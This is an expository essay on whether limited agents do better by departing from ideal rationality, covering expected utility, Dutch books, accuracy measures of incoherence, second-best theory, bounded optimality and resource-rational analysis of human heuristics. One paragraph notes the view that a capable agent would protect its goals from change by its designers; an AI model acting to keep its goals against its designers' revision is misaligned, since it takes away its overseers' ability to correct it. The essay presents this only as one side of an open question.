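# Whether Limited Agents Can Rationally Depart from Ideal Rationality, and Whether Designers Can Fix an Agent's Ideals

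## Ideal rationality, limited agents and the two questions

Ideal rationality is the standard of belief and choice in decision theory, the study of how an agent should act when it is unsure what will happen. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. An ideally rational agent has consistent degrees of belief, revises them correctly as evidence comes in, and always takes the action with the highest expected value. Philosophers have used this standard to define good reasoning, economists to model buyers and sellers, and computer scientists to set a target for the systems they build.

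No agent with finite time and memory can meet the standard of ideal rationality in a complex world. Some writers hold that a limited agent should come as close to the ideal as it can, while others hold that it often does better by departing from it. A related dispute is whether the goals and standards a designer gives an agent will last once the agent learns or changes itself.

### The ideal in one small decision

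A walker has to decide whether to take an umbrella. In the version of this example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the probability of rain is 0.6. If that number expresses how strongly she believes that it will rain, it is a credence, a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. She also puts a number, a utility, on each way the walk could turn out: 10 for staying dry with nothing to carry, 5 for staying dry with an umbrella to carry, 0 for getting wet. The expected utility of an action A is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability of that outcome o if she takes the action:

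EU(A) = Σ P(o if A) × U(o)

Leaving the umbrella at home comes to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it comes to 5 whatever the weather, so she takes it.

The utilities have to express how much better one outcome is than another, as well as the order of preference. Changing them to 8, 4 and 2 keeps the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it. Decision theorists measure the distances between utilities with lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

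Credences must be coherent, which means that they obey the rules of probability: a walker with credence 0.6 in rain has credence 0.4 in no rain. They must also change in the right way. Take a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% blue, and a witness who identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. The witness says that the cab in an accident was blue. In 100 such accidents he would rightly call 12 blue cabs blue and wrongly call 17 green cabs blue, so the credence that this cab was blue should be 12/29, or about 0.41. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put versions of this problem to several hundred people, and the commonest answer was 0.8. (Some of the critics whose replies appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* deny that 0.41 is clearly the right answer.)

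The best-known argument for multiplying utilities by probabilities and adding them up, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, starts from four conditions on preferences, known as axioms. Completeness means that, given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that an agent that likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A. Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B, so no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse even the tiniest risk of it. Independence means that mixing two options, in the same proportion, with some third option doesn't change how the agent ranks them.

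Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if some assignment of utilities makes the agent always favour the lottery with the higher expected utility. The assignment is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with temperature scales. The statistician Leonard Savage later extended the result to cases where the probabilities aren't given. He used a longer list of axioms to derive both the agent's credences and its utilities from its preferences alone. Having coherent preferences, then, means obeying the axioms. An agent can do this without calculating expected utilities, as long as it chooses as if it had calculated them.

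All four axioms have had critics. Completeness requires that everyone be able to rank teaching two more people to read against letting two more people reach the age of sixty, and it is not obvious that they must. The economist Maurice Allais devised a case that challenges independence. Offered $2,400 for certain, or a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, many people take the certain sum. Offered a 34% chance of $2,400 or a 33% chance of $2,500, many of the same people take the chance of $2,500. The second choice only removes a 66% chance of $2,400 from each option in the first, so independence rules out this pair of answers, yet many people who see this still feel no urge to change them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) also lists difficulties raised by infinite values, goods that resist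 comparison, credences too vague for a single number, and aversion to risk. These objections concern what even an unlimited agent should do, and limited agents would still face difficulties if every objection were settled in favor of expected utility.

### Why no finite agent meets it

The ideal requires an agent to see, immediately and without effort, everything that follows from what it already believes. It does not require the agent to know everything, since the expectation is taken over the agent's own credences.

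Even consistency is out of reach for a limited agent. A set of beliefs is consistent if all of them can be true together, and the textbook test is to list every combination of true and false and look for one that makes every belief true. Each independent belief doubles the list, so 10 beliefs give 1,024 combinations and n beliefs give 2ⁿ. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Cherniak (1988) imagined a computer that checks one line of the list in the time light takes to cross a proton. In 20 billion years, longer than the universe has existed, it would check fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ lines, but a set of 138 independent beliefs needs more than 3 × 10⁴¹. Cherniak roughly estimated that a person stores more than two million words, facts, memories and goals.

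The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* has a similar figure for 140 beliefs, where it is mistakenly labelled as the number of pairs of beliefs. There are only 9,730 pairs among 140 beliefs, and a patient person could check them in a week. But checking pairs is not enough, because beliefs can be consistent two at a time and still be inconsistent together. "Ann or Bob is at home", "Ann is out" and "Bob is out" are an example.

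Cherniak's number applies to one crude method, and better methods can check many sets of beliefs much faster. His other point holds for any method. Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that once beliefs contain words such as "all" and "some", no algorithm, however fast the machine running it, can determine for every set of premises and every sentence whether the sentence follows.

Choosing well is as hard as believing consistently. In 1995 the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, pointed out that selecting an action takes computation and computation takes time, so that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments. They described a chess program that works through the game until it finds the right move. It will find it, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. The program has the ability in principle to do the right thing, and as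 a chess player it is useless. (The programs that now beat every human player do so by searching selectively, without working the game out to the end.)

Savage saw this difficulty in his own theory. Someone betting on a remote digit of π already accepts the mathematics that determines it, so the theory requires her to compute the digit, even if computing it costs more than the prize. He concluded that "some departures from theory are inevitable, and some even laudable". He wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking, and suspected, but could not show, that trying to do so would lead to paradox.

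### Bounded rationality and satisficing

A bounded agent is one with limited time, memory, computing power or information. The term goes back to the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon listed what ideal rationality demands: a definite value for every possible outcome, a complete ranking of those values, and a definite probability for each outcome of each action. He found no evidence that people make such calculations when a choice is at all complex. He argued that economists should replace the ideal with a kind of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms really have, in the environments where they live. He later called this bounded rationality.

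Simon's main proposal was satisficing. The agent sets an aspiration level, which is a threshold for what counts as good enough. It then looks through its options and takes the first that reaches the threshold. Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. The obvious objection is that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. Simon replied that offers may come one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before he sees the next. Simon discussed separately how the seller might rationally choose his threshold.

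Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ variations. By looking for a clearly winning position and testing only the replies that might spoil it, he cut the search in two trial positions to fewer than 100 lines each. He did not at first present satisficing as an improvement on the ideal, and wrote that people "satisfice because they have not the wits to maximize". Later writers dispute whether simple methods are only a poor substitute.

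### Acts, procedures and goals

A departure from ideal rationality is any belief, choice, rule or preference that violates the ideal, whether or not it benefits the agent. An agent can depart from the ideal in what it does, how it decides what to do, or what it wants, and an argument about one kind of departure often fails for another.

The distinction between an act and the procedure behind it, meaning the method or program that produces it, also comes from Simon. *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) calls behaviour substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals in the given conditions, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. The cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements is the right answer however anyone arrives at it. There is also a best route for a salesman who wants the shortest path through many cities, but no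 computer could compare all the routes, so a useful theory has to be about good ways of searching.

An experiment that Simon describes shows how the verdict on an act can differ from the verdict on the habit behind it. Subjects see a random string of symbols, 70% of them X and 30% O, and earn a reward for each correct prediction. Always predicting X would be right 70% of the time, but almost nobody does that. People look for a pattern, guess X about as often as it appears, and are right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Every guess of O departs from ideal rationality and lowers the expected reward. The habit of looking for patterns is harder to condemn, since many sequences outside the laboratory do have them. Inconsistent credences raise the same issue, because a method of forming beliefs may allow some inconsistency and still be the best one available.

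Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) write in *(Ir)rationality in AI* that researchers in artificial intelligence mostly assess behaviour, partly because what an agent does is usually easier to observe than how it reasons.

Goals need separate treatment because expected utility theory takes them as given. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, both get nothing. Responders often refuse offers of 30% or less, even when both players are anonymous. A responder who would rather an unfair proposer got nothing than receive $20 herself maximises her expected utility by refusing. Anyone who thinks she has gone wrong must be measuring her success by something other than her own preferences, such as money, and by that measure her preferences are distorted.

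### What counts as doing better

"Better" can mean that the agent gets more of what it wants, as measured by its own utilities. In Savage's example of the digit of π, the bettor who declines to compute the digit ends up with more money, which is what she wanted.

Biologists and some economists judge success by which kinds of agent survive and multiply in competition with others. This kind of success needs no deliberation. Honey bees and flowers settle into stable strategies through inheritance, without foresight. Choices that look incoherent can also succeed in this sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an animal whose choices over time violate transitivity may still gain food at the highest possible rate, because the options available now carry information about which options will soon vanish or return.

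If somebody built the agent, there is also the designer's goal, the standard by which the designer judges the agent's behaviour. It may differ from the agent's internal goal, the goal or reward that the agent itself pursues. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi attribute some of the apparent irrationality of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to this kind of difference, because people evaluate the models by measures other than those used to train them.

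Whether the responder who turns down $20 did well depends on which of these measures we use. By her own utilities, she did well. If money decides who stays in the game, she did badly, unless later proposers hear of her refusal and offer her more. If the responder is a bargaining program that a firm built to earn money, the firm will count the $20 as lost, however well the refusal served the program's internal goal. Many disputes about departures from ideal rationality depend on which measure the writer has in mind, and some disappear once that is clear.

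### The two questions

The first question is whether a bounded agent does better by departing from ideal rationality, either because of its limits or because of how others respond to it. The most conservative view is that the ideal remains the target, and an agent reasons better the closer it comes to it. Russell and Subramanian apply the standard to programs rather than single acts. The right agent, in their view, runs whichever program does best in its environment among those its machine can run, a property they call bounded optimality. Researchers who study heuristics, simple decision rules that ignore some of the available information, hold that such rules can beat fuller calculation, and some writers extend the claim to inconsistent beliefs. A view from game theory is that binding commitments and distorted preferences can benefit an agent because other agents see them and adjust. These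 views differ on whether a rational procedure can produce an irrational act, and on whether departures expose an agent to ruin by exploiters (through a money pump, a series of acceptable trades that ends in a sure loss) or by fitter competitors.

The second question is whether designers can fix an agent's ideals. Designers must first decide which goal to give the agent. The natural view is that it should have the designer's own goal, while the contrary view is that a limited agent may serve that goal better by pursuing a different one. People also disagree about whether the goal will last. Some expect a capable agent to protect its goals from change, since an agent with new goals would no longer work for the old ones. Others expect learning and self-modification (changes an agent makes to its own program, beliefs or goals) to alter or corrupt its goals. Still others think designers should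 leave an agent's standards open to revision rather than try to settle them for good.

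## Coming as close to the ideal as possible

An ideal that nobody can reach may still guide people. The philosopher Lyle Zynda compared coherence to the specification for a cylindrical machine part. No lathe turns a perfect cylinder, but a machinist who has the specification can tell which of two parts is better, and has a reason to want better tools.

The comparison holds only if coming closer to the ideal is better, even for an agent that still falls short. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), the philosopher Julia Staffel argues that becoming more rational is like learning a language, where every improvement helps, rather than competing for a dream job, where the runner-up gets nothing. She thinks less irrational credences are generally more accurate and better at guiding action. Her case builds on two older arguments for perfect coherence, one about bets and one about accuracy.

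### A sure loss and a needless error

Suppose a walker has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. Her credences add up to 1.2, but they should add up to 1. She regards $0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker who sells her both tickets takes $1.20 and pays out $1, so she loses $0.20 whatever the weather. If her credences had added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets from her instead.

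Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti, building on Frank Ramsey's work, showed that every incoherent set of credences allows a Dutch book and that no coherent set does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the usual conclusion, which is that credences ought to obey the rules of probability. The argument has some force even if no bookmaker ever offers the bets, because the walker still values a pair of tickets at $1.20 when the pair is certain to pay exactly $1.

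The argument from accuracy does not involve money. A true statement has the value 1 and a false one the value 0, and the error of a credence is its squared distance from that value. If it rains, the walker's total error is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it stays dry, the two terms swap and the total is the same. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would give her an error of 0.50 either way, so she can know that they are more accurate than her own without knowing whether it will rain. James Joyce and others have proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate however things turn out, and that no coherent set can be improved on in this way.

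The proof does not work for every measure of error. Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means anyone with a coherent credence expects that credence to be more accurate than any other. Unsquared distance from the truth is not strictly proper. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain would expect an error of 0.48 from her own credence and only 0.40 from being certain of rain, so she would have a reason to become certain without any new evidence.

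### Measuring the distance from coherence

Both arguments distinguish coherent credences from incoherent ones. To compare two incoherent people, Staffel needs a measure of how far each is from coherence. In *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, Staffel (2015) compared several candidates and favoured one based on sure losses, together with a matching distance measure.

The distance is the total amount by which an agent's credences would have to change to become coherent. The walker could move each of hers by 0.1, a total of 0.2, which matches the $0.20 she stood to lose. De Bona and Staffel explain in *Updating Incoherent Credences* (2021) that the two figures always agree if no bet has a stake of more than $1. Without a cap, the bookmaker could make the loss as large as he liked by raising the stakes. Other measures of distance use the squares of the changes, or only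 the largest change.

The table compares the walker's credences with some alternatives.

| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Sure loss | Squared error if it rains | Squared error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | $0.20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | $0.10 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | $0.05 | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | none | 0.72 | 0.32 |

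Going halfway, to 0.55 and 0.55, brings part of both benefits. In 2017 Glauber De Bona and Staffel proved more generally that, under certain conditions on the measure of error, any step straight towards the nearest coherent credences reduces both the incoherence and the error, whatever the facts turn out to be. They later showed that following the same path can reduce both the error and the sure loss.

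The theorem guarantees that some route toward coherence helps, but other routes may not. A walker who changes her credences in rain and no rain from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.3 and 0.75 cuts her sure loss to $0.05, but if it rains, her error doubles to about 1.05. Even moving to the fully coherent credences 0.4 and 0.6 would increase her error if it rains.

A theorem from 2024 covers the comparisons that the earlier one leaves out. The squared distance between an agent's credences and the nearest coherent ones equals the largest reduction in squared error that she could guarantee by changing her credences. This is 0.02 for the walker at 0.6 and 0.6, but only 0.00125 for the walker at 0.3 and 0.75, so the second walker is passing up a smaller sure gain. That doesn't settle whether her credences are better. It seems a worse mistake to turn down a certain extra $90 than a certain extra $1, and anyone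 who thinks the same of accuracy can rank all incoherent credences by their distance from coherence. But this ranking rests on an intuition, and a walker who gets soaked at 0.3 and 0.75 would have been more accurate at 0.6 and 0.6.

### What the agent already knows

Someone who has no idea where her incoherence came from can sensibly move to the nearest coherent credences. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, discusses Joshua, who knows more than that. He knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, and his credence in heads is correctly 0.2, but his credence in tails is also 0.2. Moving to the nearest coherent credences, 0.5 and 0.5, is certain to cut his squared error from 0.68 to 0.50. But he would do better to keep his credence in heads and raise his credence in tails to 0.8. His error would then be 1.28 if the coin landed heads and 0.08 if it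 landed tails, which averages 0.32 when weighted by the chances he knows.

Joshua's choices can also get worse as his sure loss shrinks. Suppose he can choose between two options. The first is worth 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails. The second loses him 1 on heads and is worth 6 on tails. By the known chances, the first has an expected value of 3.8 and the second 4.6. With his present credence in heads, he takes the second. Once that credence passes 1/3 on its way to 0.5, he switches to the first, which has the lower expected value.

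Konek concludes that the size of an agent's sure loss is a poor measure of how well its credences guide action. A conspiracy theorist and an expert forecaster may both be coherent, and so equally safe from sure loss, yet the forecaster's credences guide action much better. He proposes measuring how far the actions that a credence recommends fall short of the best available, averaged over the choices the agent might face. These averages are strictly proper scoring rules, so Joyce's result applies to them too, and any incoherent set of credences is certain to guide action worse than some coherent set.

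With this amendment, a conclusion similar to Staffel's still holds. From any incoherent starting point, some small step towards coherence is certain to improve both accuracy and guidance, provided that the measures of the two are similar enough. Konek shows why this condition is needed with credences of 0.9 in a claim and 0.2 in its negation, for which he names two respectable scoring rules where no single step is certain to improve both. He has proved the result only for an agent with credences in one claim and its negation, his measure of guidance covers only choices between two options, and he does not fully defend the condition.

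Staffel can accept what Konek says about Joshua's best route, because her theory is meant to evaluate credences, not to advise people on changing them. In *Settling the Unsettled*, a review of Staffel's book, Jackson finds this disappointing, because imperfect thinkers might have hoped to use an account of rationality meant for them. The distinction between evaluation and advice also does not answer Konek's other complaint, because a bad measure of practical value is equally a fault in both.

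### Learning from incoherent credences

Agents also have to revise their credences as they get new evidence. Under the standard rule, conditionalization, an agent that learns B sets its credence in A to its old credence in "A and B" divided by its old credence in B. The rule assumes that the old credences were coherent. In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic applies a version of it to incoherent agents and argues that luck may then determine which of two agents is closer to coherence.

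Babic's agents have opinions about a coin's chance θ of landing tails, which can be any number from 0 to 1. Each agent's credence forms a curve over these numbers, and coherence requires the area under the curve to be 1. Agent A's curve is 1/(1 − θ), which has an infinite area. Agent B's is 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which has an area of π, so B is closer to coherence. They toss the coin once. If it lands tails, they multiply their curves by θ, which leaves A's area infinite and reduces B's to π/2. If it lands heads, they multiply by 1 − θ. B's area is again π/2, but A's curve becomes flat with an area of 1, so A is now perfectly coherent. Both agents respond to the evidence in the same way, and Babic thinks the coin toss should not determine which of them is more rational.

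The toss changes the ranking without making either agent less coherent, and B's area gets closer to 1 whichever way the coin lands. The example also omits the usual last step of updating, rescaling the curve so that its area is 1. Without rescaling, even a perfectly coherent agent becomes incoherent, since a flat curve with an area of 1 has an area of only 1/2 after a single toss. Babic omits this step on purpose, because it would erase the incoherence that Staffel wants to measure. He argues that if agents do rescale, it matters only whether a curve can be rescaled at all, not how incoherent it is. He objects to the argument from accuracy but finds the argument from sure losses compelling.

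De Bona and Staffel respond by changing the updating rule. Suppose Jane and Clara each have credence 0.9 that it will rain tomorrow, 0.1 that it won't, 0.4 that it will rain and the train will be late, and 0.4 that it will rain and the train will be on time. The last two add up to 0.8 when they should add up to 0.9, so each woman is open to a sure loss of $0.10. If it rains, Jane plans to adopt credence 0.5 that the train will be late, and Clara plans to adopt 0.3. A bookmaker who knows their plans can place some bets now and others after the rain starts. Jane's plan doesn't increase her sure loss, but Clara's increases hers by $0.13.

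De Bona and Staffel favour plans that, like Jane's, add nothing to the loss. For coherent agents, this amounts to ordinary conditionalization. Incoherent agents who follow such plans end up coherent, so no ranking remains that luck could reverse. But the rule covers only a finite number of statements with credences between 0 and 1, so it doesn't apply to Babic's curve, which has infinite area. This limits the reply, because statisticians often start from such curves.

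### The theory of the second best

The same work on updating shows that an agent who already breaks some of the ideal's rules can sometimes come closer to the ideal by breaking another. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that an agent should obey as many of the rules as it can. If Jane's credence in no rain is raised to 0.2 and her other credences stay the same, the rule for conditional credences requires her credence that the train will be late, given rain, to be 0.4 divided by 0.9, or 4/9. Her sure loss is about $0.144 if she obeys this rule, but $0.10 if she breaks it and settles on 0.5, because her other credences are already incoherent.

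Economists have known the general pattern since 1956, when Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published their theory of the second best. The best arrangement of an economy, or of anything with interacting parts, has to satisfy several conditions at once. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that if one condition cannot be met, meeting the others may no longer be best. Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, explains that this tends to happen when the parts affect one another. For example, petrol is useless without a car, a second car adds little to the first, and someone who enjoys both drinking and driving should not do them together. Where the parts contribute independently, an agent can safely improve any of them it is able to.

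Daoust applies the theorem to credences by imagining a believer, Anna, who can have only certain combinations of them. She can still be fully rational under one restriction, but under a second she can get as close as possible to the ideal only by giving up a relation between her credences that held at the ideal. Since she is still minimising her total distance from the ideal, her case counts against satisfying the ideal's conditions one by one, but not against Staffel's proposal. Staffel herself had concluded that thinkers who cannot comply with one principle "must also violate other principles of rationality" to be as rational as they can.

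The danger is greater where being close to the best state is not the same as doing well. Daoust pictures a low hill and a high one with a valley between them. A walker on the side of the low hill who cannot cross the valley should climb the low hill, even though this takes her away from the higher summit. For coherence alone, De Bona and Staffel's 2017 theorem shows that every step along the direct route brings a gain, so there is no valley to cross. Staffel grants that second-best problems can arise when the ideal has several sources that sometimes conflict.

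It is less clear how far the theorem applies to bounded agents. The theorem requires a restriction on which credences an agent can hold together, and Daoust concedes that the limits usually studied, such as how many inferences an agent can make, are not easily expressed that way.

### The price of getting closer

None of these results accounts for the effort or possible loss of accuracy involved in moving towards coherence. The nearest coherent credences are easy to find for one claim and its negation but very hard to find for thousands of connected claims, and some researchers argue that pursuing coherence can itself reduce accuracy. Staffel makes some allowance for the effort. People often treat a highly probable claim as simply true, as when someone who is almost sure that a shop is open sets off without considering that it might be closed. Adjusting every other credence to fit that assumption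 would take a great deal of computation. According to Jackson, Staffel therefore lets people skip the adjustment and accepts the slight incoherence that results. This departure from coherence benefits thinkers because their abilities are limited, and it is small enough for Staffel to allow.

Logical truths pose another problem for the idea that closer is better. Suppose two students consider a logical truth that neither has yet proved. Coherence requires credence 1 in it, so a student who jumps to 1 on a hunch is closer to the ideal than one who stays at 0.5, yet most people would call the second student more reasonable. Staffel answers that the first student has the credence that is rational to hold, while the second holds hers in a rational way. Jackson objects that this makes everyone's evidence fully support every logical truth, including those the person could never work out even with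 unlimited time. Even if Staffel is right, a student who cannot yet tell which statements are logical truths can only choose how to try to find out.

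## Finding the best program for a limited machine

A student who can't yet prove a theorem can still choose how to work on it, and some methods are better than others. Russell and Subramanian based their theory of limited agents on this idea, so the designer in it looks for the best program instead of the best act.

### Four standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian compared four standards that a designer might aim for. Perfect rationality is the familiar ideal of always taking the action with the highest expected utility. In their notation, an agent function f assigns an action to every possible history of observations, and V(f, E) is the expected utility of following f in a set of environments E. The utility is the designer's measure of success, and the agent need not represent it at all. A perfectly rational agent follows

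f* = the function f that maximises V(f, E), out of all possible functions.

This formula doesn't mention a machine, so the best function may call for answers sooner than any real machine can compute them.

Calculative rationality drops the speed requirement. The program only has to eventually return the action that would have been right when it started deliberating, even if the situation has changed by then. The chess program that may take 10⁵⁰ times too long meets this standard, although it would run out of time and lose the game.

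Metalevel rationality, which the statistician I. J. Good called Type II rationality in 1971, is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Type I rationality ignores them. With a time limit on each move, a Type II chess program would examine the lines of play that lead it to the best move it could find within the limit. But choosing which lines to examine also takes computation. This choice is often harder than the original problem, and it can lead to a regress of deciding how to decide. Rules that take little computation, such as a limit on how many moves ahead to look, direct the search well in practice. By the Type II standard, though, such a rule fails on any move where a different search would have found a better one.

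Bounded optimality applies the standard to programs. Let M be the machine, L(M) the finite set of programs it can run, and V(l, M, E) the expected utility when M runs program l in the environments E. A bounded-optimal agent runs

l* = the program l that maximises V(l, M, E), out of the programs in L(M).

This definition leaves out the many functions from observations to actions that no program can compute fast enough on M. Since the set of programs is finite, one of them must be at least as good as all the others. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has 2²⁶ bits, about 67 million, so it can hold 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Only a tiny share of them play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected score under tournament rules, though nobody knows which.

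Good's difficulty disappears when the designer is choosing a program. A search rule that takes little computation may pick a poor line in one position and still belong to the best program, because the program must handle every position it meets and spends computation on its search rule each time. The designer does the optimising once, in advance, and the machine runs the result. Russell and Subramanian grant that Good may have had something like this in mind, although he wrote about finding the right deliberation for each decision.

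Expected utility still determines which program is best, but that program may never calculate an expected utility, and it may take actions that ideal rationality would rule out. On this view, a departure from ideal rationality is justified if the best available program makes it.

### Sorting letters before the next one arrives

Russell and Subramanian illustrated the theory with a simulated mail sorter. The machine scans the zip code on a letter, a neural network reads it, and the machine sends the letter to a bin. When the next letter arrives, the machine has to act on the best answer it has so far or reject the letter. They assumed that a network running for t seconds reads the code correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59% for a one-second network, 83% for two seconds and 99% for five.

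A program for this machine is a list of networks to run one after another. If the designer knows exactly when the next letter will come, the best program runs only the most accurate network that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the result's value by a fixed amount c, the best program runs only the network for which accuracy minus c times running time is highest. Running several networks can be worthwhile when the deadline is uncertain.

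A smaller example shows how to calculate the value of a list. Suppose there are three rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. If the machine runs them in order, the two-second rule finishes at 2 seconds and the five-second rule at 7. The seven-second rule would finish at 14, which is too late. The deadline has a 50% chance of falling between 2 and 7 seconds and a 30% chance of falling between 7 and 10, so the list is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running only the seven-second rule is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. (Running only the five-second rule is also worth 0.25, so the short rule adds nothing in this case.)

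The mail sorter's designer could choose from 40 networks, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. Even if the designer considers only lists that go from less accurate to more accurate networks, there are 2⁴⁰ of them, about a trillion. Russell and Subramanian gave an algorithm that finds the best list in a number of steps proportional to n²L, where n is the number of networks and L is their total running time. For the mail sorter, n²L is 1,600 × 820, or about 1.3 million.

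The sorter performed best at about six letters a minute, where the best list did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. When the average gap between letters was 20 seconds, the list's advantage grew as the gaps became more irregular. Simple rules of thumb were less reliable. Picking the network with a 90% chance of finishing worked badly when letters came quickly, and picking the one with a 50% chance worked badly when they came slowly. The exact figures depend on the assumed accuracy curve, and the machine is far simpler than most agents of interest. But the example shows that a designer can sometimes prove that a program is the best one for its machine.

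### One program for every deadline

For more complicated machines, finding the exact best program is likely to be very difficult, and a small change in the hardware might make a different program best. Computer scientists face a similar problem when they compare algorithms, and they deal with it by ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian did the same in defining asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has this property if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every other program l′ and every level of complexity n above n₀,

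V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n).

Here kM is the machine M made k times faster, and V* is a program's worst result in environments of complexity n. So a fixed increase in speed is enough for the program to match any other program's worst-case performance in all sufficiently complex environments.

This looser standard allows a single program to be good under any deadline. To construct it, the designer takes the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. The machine runs them in order and keeps the best answer so far. Suppose that a rival program on the original machine produces its answer at time t. One of the deadlines in the series lies between t and 2t, and the program for that deadline does at least as well as the rival. Because each deadline is double the one before, this program and all the shorter ones together take less than 4t.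 A machine four times as fast will therefore finish them before time t. (If the programs in the series are themselves only asymptotically optimal, the machine needs extra speed for that as well.)

With the three rules above, the series has no rule for the 1-second deadline, the two-second rule for the 2- and 4-second deadlines, and the seven-second rule for the 8-second deadline. On the faster machine, the series gives an answer worth 0.2 after half a second and one worth 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. Under the random 10-second deadline, the series is worth about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine. Most of the gain comes from the extra speed. A program designed for that deadline and the faster machine would be worth about 0.58, so not knowing the deadline lowers the value only slightly in this example.

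The machine still needs a rule for when to stop. It can stop when the next letter arrives, but where time simply costs money, no event marks the end, so the designer has to supply an aspiration level. The program then stops at the first answer that reaches that level. Simon's satisficing can therefore be part of a program that meets a demanding standard of optimality.

### The best program for a human brain

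Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, applied bounded optimality to people. The brain takes the place of the machine, and the heuristics it can carry out take the place of the programs. The best heuristic for a situation is the one that maximises

the expected utility of the resulting judgement or decision − the expected cost of the time and mental resources it uses.

A researcher first describes the problem that some part of the mind solves, then makes assumptions about which operations the mind can perform and how much time and effort each one takes. She uses these to derive the best heuristic, compares its predictions with people's behaviour and revises the assumptions if the two don't match. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly solved this optimisation problem already, so they don't suppose that people solve it in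 their heads. Because those processes have limits too, Lieder and Griffiths expect people's heuristics to be imperfect.

People who estimate an unknown number by adjusting a starting value tend to stop too close to it, a bias called anchoring. Psychologists had often concluded from this that people think too little. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) modelled the process as a chain of random adjustments that would settle on the estimates the evidence supports if it ran long enough. They found that estimates become reasonably accurate long before then. Since every adjustment takes time, it can be best to stop while the estimate is still biased towards the starting value.

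A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose the starting value is 30 units too high and each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining error. The score drops by one point for each unit of final error and by two points for each adjustment. The first adjustment removes 6 units and the fifth removes about 2.5, but the sixth would remove slightly less than 2, so it isn't worth making. The best policy stops after five adjustments, with the estimate still almost 10 units too high. If the penalty for error is halved, the best policy stops after two, with the estimate about 19 units too high.

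The model therefore predicts that people will adjust more when accuracy matters more and less when speed matters more. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) confirmed both predictions in two experiments, for starting values that people generated themselves and for values that the experimenters supplied. This is evidence that anchoring responds to incentives rather than being a fixed flaw. It is weaker evidence that people stop adjusting at the best point, because anyone who tries harder when more is at stake would show the same pattern.

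Other studies measure how far people are from the optimum. In work that Lieder and Griffiths review, people planning a series of choices achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent, and their planning steps matched the optimal strategy about 55% of the time. When people judged which way a set of dots was moving, they gathered too much information before deciding.

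The most impressive result, I would say, needs no such measurement of distance.

A computer search for the best way to choose between gambles produced a heuristic that psychologists had not described before. It looks only at what each gamble pays in the most likely outcome and takes the first that pays enough. A later experiment found that people use this heuristic, as predicted, specifically in the kind of problem where it is optimal.

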